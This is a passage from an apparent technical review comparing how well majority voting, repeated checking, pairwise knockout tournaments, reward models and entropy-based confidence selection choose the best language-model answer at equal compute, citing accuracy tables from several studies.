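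Waiting time depends mainly on the number of rounds. If a verdict takes as long as an answer and there are enough machines to run each round in parallel, a league or round-robin takes twice as long as a vote, and a knockout among 32 answers takes six times as long.

On a single machine, running time depends mostly on the total number of tokens. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) estimated that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU takes 33 seconds to write 16 solutions of about 6,000 tokens each, 67 seconds for 32 and 268 seconds for 128. They also tried a method that pauses all 16 solutions every 128 tokens, drops the least confident and copies the others. It wrote about as many tokens as ordinary sampling but took 68 seconds instead of 33. Most of the delay came from running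 the GPU in short bursts, and about a third came from waiting for every solution to finish its step. A knockout tournament pauses only a few times, so it should be delayed much less.

### Voting against repeated checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, ran the most careful comparison at a fixed budget. One option was to spend everything on solutions and take a majority vote. The other was to write fewer solutions and have the same model check each one V times, reasoning step by step before deciding whether it was correct. The selector then returned the solution with the highest average verdict. They measured cost as

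C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With λ = 1 and V = 4, a budget of 160 pays for 32 solutions, as in the first table. Their main experiments used λ = 2 and up to 32 checks, so a fully checked solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones. The formula counts only the tokens the model writes, and λ comes from the length limits they set, so the real cost could be somewhat different.

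With 32 checks per solution, Llama-3.1-8B needed a quarter as many solutions as voting to do equally well, but 8 times as much compute. Checking therefore looked efficient at equal S but not at equal compute. The table gives the results for each model, with compute as a multiple of what voting used.

| Generator and test | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Largest gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
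|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted only | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | Prompted only | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted only | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting did better than checking at low compute budgets for every model. Checking overtook it only after voting had stopped improving, which happened at about 128 solutions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After that, even a judge that needs a lot of compute can be a better use of it than more votes.

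Some of these gains amount to only a few problems. The MATH tests used 128 problems and the GPQA test 64, so a 3.8% gain is at most five problems and a 2.5% gain at most two. The near-doubling on AIME 2024 is much larger. Singhi and colleagues also found that the hardest MATH problems, where correct answers are too rare to win a vote, benefited most, by up to 30% relative to voting.

They then found that as the compute budget C grew, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. A budget 100 times larger should therefore go with about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each. *OpenDeepThink* similarly recommended using a larger tournament budget mainly for more candidates.

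The judge here assessed one solution at a time, so the crossover point may not apply to tournaments. Chen and colleagues' knockout tournament overtook voting much earlier, using 8 candidates and 36 calls to beat a vote over 64 candidates. They also used two models together and a different set of questions, so the difference between the two studies can't be attributed to pairwise judging alone.

Checking takes less compute if a small scorer first selects which candidates get a compute-heavy check. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) tested this on the steps of a solution. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model proposed several next steps, and a program discarded any that broke explicit rules. A small network ranked the rest, and only the top few went to the verifier. On 500 MATH problems, this method reached 55.2% accuracy with an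 average of 44.8 verifier calls, while verifying every proposed step reached 45.0% with 64 calls.

Qu's baselines are closer to ordinary best-of-N. With 64 complete solutions per problem, choosing by the verifier's scores took 64 verifier calls and gave 42.4%, while a majority vote without the verifier gave 44.6%. Qu's main measure of compute counts only verifier calls, so it leaves out the compute needed to run the small network.

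### Tournaments against reward models

*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) judges solutions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 432,000 judgments of pairs of maths solutions. The model reads two solutions, reasons about both and marks each correct or incorrect. The knockout tournament pairs only candidates with different final answers. If the model marks both correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both incorrect, both drop out. The tournament ends when all remaining candidates have the same answer. Each comparison eliminates at least one candidate, so a pool of 64 needs at most 63 comparisons.

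Liu and colleagues compared this method with eight reward models and majority voting, using the same number of candidates for each. The first three columns of results below show accuracy in percent with 64 candidates. The last column shows the knockout with 32 candidates, which takes at most 63 calls, about as many as the vote over 64.

| Generator and test | Best reward model, N = 64 | Vote, N = 64 | Knockout, N = 64 | Knockout, N = 32 |
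|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-500 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad Bench | 20.1 | 23.3 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Olympiad Bench | 41.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Olympiad Bench | 32.4 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 |

With the same number of sampled answers, the knockout beats the vote by 2.9 points on average. With the same number of calls, it leads by 1.9 points, winning five tests and tying one. With half the budget (a knockout among 16 answers against a vote over 32), the lead shrinks to 0.6 points, and the knockout loses both tests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. As in Singhi and colleagues' result, judging helps more as the budget grows, but here it helps at far smaller budgets.

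Counting calls overstates the knockout's compute in those 70-billion-parameter rows. Singhi and colleagues treat the compute per token as proportional to the size of the model writing it, so a call to the 7-billion-parameter judge takes about a tenth as much compute as a call to the generator. By that measure, a knockout over 32 answers takes roughly as much compute as a vote over 35. At N = 32 the knockout won by 2.8 points on MATH-500 and by 0.8 on Olympiad Bench.

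A reward model takes much less compute to run than the judge, so at equal compute it could choose from a larger pool, but that probably wouldn't help. The reward models' scores barely changed between 16 and 64 candidates, and voting, which needs no extra compute, already did at least as well as the best of them in five of the six rows. The judge did have an advantage over most of the reward models, which came ready-made, because Liu and colleagues trained it on competition and school mathematics.

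For a fairer test of pairwise judging, Liu and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same solutions with the same training compute. The pointwise judge needs one call per candidate, almost the same number as the knockout, although each knockout call reads two solutions. With 64 candidates from Qwen, the knockout was right 79.2% of the time. Discarding the solutions that the pointwise judge rejected and then voting gave 78.6%, or three fewer problems out of 500. Returning the solution with the judge's highest score gave 76.4%, down from 78.6% with 16 candidates, a decline like the one in the opening example of overoptimization. The knockout improved slightly as the pool grew.

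*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a larger gap in accuracy between a tournament and a reward model, and a larger difference in compute. It trains its judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for picking the better of two answers and −1 otherwise, and they reason at length before each verdict. Every selector chose from the same 32 answers to each question from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA.

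| Selector | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Knockout, 7-billion-parameter judge | 66.8% |
| Knockout, 32-billion-parameter judge | 77.4% |
| Knockout, 32-billion-parameter judge, five votes per match | 79.7% |

The knockout needed 31 long pieces of reasoning per question, or 155 with five votes per match, while the reward model produced 32 numbers. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, which was possible because all these questions have short final answers. We therefore can't tell how much of the 21.6-point lead majority voting would have matched with the same compute.

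Much of the lead may come from the judge's reasoning rather than the tournament. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for a judge trained on the same pairs to answer without reasoning. Extra comparisons made far less difference. With eight candidates on MATH, the large judge's accuracy was 90.0% with a knockout (7 comparisons) and 90.3% with a round-robin and Elo ratings (28 comparisons). Eight votes per pair raised the knockout to 90.4% (56 comparisons) and the round-robin to 90.5% (224 comparisons), so using 32 times as many comparisons as the single-vote knockout added half a point.

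### The proof-grading comparison

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, OpenAI's o3 wrote the proofs, judged the comparisons and served as the pointwise grader that beat both tournaments at every pool size. The test used 29 contest problems with 16 proofs each, and experts marked every proof out of 7. The grader scored each proof five times and took the median. When it chose from all 16 proofs, its picks averaged 4.14 points, against 4.62 for the best possible picks. Picks by an o3 judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

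The study describes pairwise selection as using much more compute than grading, which is true of the round-robin but not of the knockout. For 16 proofs, the grader made 80 calls, the round-robin 120 and the knockout 15. The knockout also processed fewer proofs in total than the grader, 30 against 80 counting repeats. A knockout with five comparisons per match would have made about as many calls as the grader, so the grader's advantage over the knockout is partly due to its greater compute.

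The grader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. In a separate test on 435 proofs, o3's marks were off by an average of 0.96 points with both documents and 1.68 without them. Without them it was too generous, especially to bad proofs. The study concludes that a strong scorer with this kind of context matters more than pairwise procedures. That is useful for grading problems whose solutions are known, but someone choosing among proofs of an unsolved problem has neither document. If the tournament judges also worked without them, the test gives little evidence about how comparison and scoring perform on equal terms.

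### A ceiling that pulls away

Confidence scores avoid most of this accounting because they add almost no compute to sampling. Intrinsic selection, the method of Giannone and colleagues, adds less than 1% to the running time. It takes the median entropy of the next-token probabilities over the last part of each answer and returns the answer with the lowest median.

The length of that last part depends on the pool:

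tail length = √(average answer length) / (average entropy per token),

within limits of 64 and 2,048 tokens. For answers averaging 6,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3, the tail is about 258 tokens. When the model is less certain overall, the tail is shorter, so that it takes in less noise. The median keeps a few uncertain tokens, such as punctuation, from dominating the score, and the program first discards the longest and shortest 5% of answers. Removing the final answer from the text before scoring didn't hurt the results, so the signal seems to come from the reasoning just before it.

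Giannone and colleagues drew pools of 8 to 128 answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 451 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A single answer was right 37.0% of the time.

| Candidates (N) | Intrinsic selection | Majority vote | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.6% | 39.4% | 58.1% |
| 16 | 40.9% | 39.5% | 62.6% |
| 32 | 40.8% | 39.6% | 66.4% |
| 64 | 40.7% | 39.6% | 70.1% |
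| 128 | 40.8% | 39.0% | 73.2% |

Sampling 16 answers instead of 8 raised the ceiling on accuracy by 4.5 points and the accuracy of intrinsic selection by 0.3. Sampling 128 answers instead of 8 used 16 times the compute and raised the accuracy of intrinsic selection by 0.2 points. Intrinsic selection captured 17% of the available gain with 8 answers and about 10% with 128. Its accuracy stayed above its level with 8 answers, so these results are no evidence of overoptimization up to 128 answers, but nearly all the compute after the first 8 answers did little to improve accuracy.

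The comparison with voting already uses equal compute. Intrinsic selection leads by 1 to 2 points on average, but the winner varies by test. Voting won on all three years of AIME, by 13 points on the 2025 contest with 128 candidates. Intrinsic selection won on HMMT, GPQA Diamond and programming, where correct answers are rarer or harder to match with one another.

Other kinds of task gave mixed results. When a model wrote code for mechanical parts from images, intrinsic selection raised the overlap between the chosen part and the correct one from 0.41 with 2 candidates to 0.47 with 128, against 0.39 for a random pick. The ceiling rose faster, from 0.53 to 0.88. On difficult medical questions graded against experts' criteria, the most confident answer was slightly worse than a random one, because a confident answer may not cover everything a good answer should.

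Adding a reward model helped only in some fields. Giannone and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter maths reward model, larger than the generator, on pools of 32 answers. The programs it scored highest were correct 14.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for programs picked at random. The best method for mathematics kept the 16 answers with the lowest entropy and weighted their votes by the reward model's scores. It solved 56.3% of the problems, compared with 52.6% for a plain vote among the same 16. This comparison doesn't count the compute used to run the reward model.

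### Which comparisons are missing

The table lists the compute each method uses beyond writing the N answers, the largest answer pool in the study, and the result of any test at roughly equal compute. "Scoring" means judging answers one at a time, with a reward model or a pointwise judge. A dash means the study has no such test.

| Selector | Extra cost | Largest N | Against voting at equal cost | Against scoring at equal cost |
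|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (Kang and colleagues) | None | 64 | Voting won on average | – |
| Intrinsic selection (Giannone and colleagues) | Under 1% more time | 128 | Won by 1 to 2 points | – |
| Repeated checking (Singhi and colleagues) | Up to 64 answers' worth per candidate | 256 | Lost at low budgets, won at high ones | Is itself scoring |
| Knockout (Chen and colleagues) | 252 comparisons for 64 answers | 64 | Won both tests, counting calls | – |
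| Knockout with five aspect judges (Guan and Du) | 70 calls for 8 answers | 16 | – | – |
| Ranking with rewriting (*OpenDeepThink*) | About 265 calls for 20 programs | 20 | – | Won on the hardest problems, 50% to 41% |
| Knockout with a trained judge (Liu and colleagues) | At most 63 comparisons for 64 answers | 64 | Won by about 2 points at 64 calls | Won by 0.6 to 2.8 points, counting calls |
| Knockout with a reasoning judge (*Reward Reasoning Model*) | 31 to 155 comparisons for 32 answers | 32 | – | – |
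| Knockout or round-robin on proofs (*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*) | 15 or 120 comparisons for 16 proofs | 16 | Voting doesn't apply | – |

None of these studies compares the two alternatives to reward models, tournaments and confidence scores, at equal compute. None compares a tournament with a reward model at equal inference compute either, since Liu and colleagues' near-equal test used a pointwise judge that writes out its reasoning. The tournaments in the table also stop at 64 candidates, and testing larger ones would take a lot of compute. With four comparisons per match, a knockout among 1,024 candidates would take 5,116 calls per question, including the calls that generate the candidates. A fair test would have to give the vote the same number.
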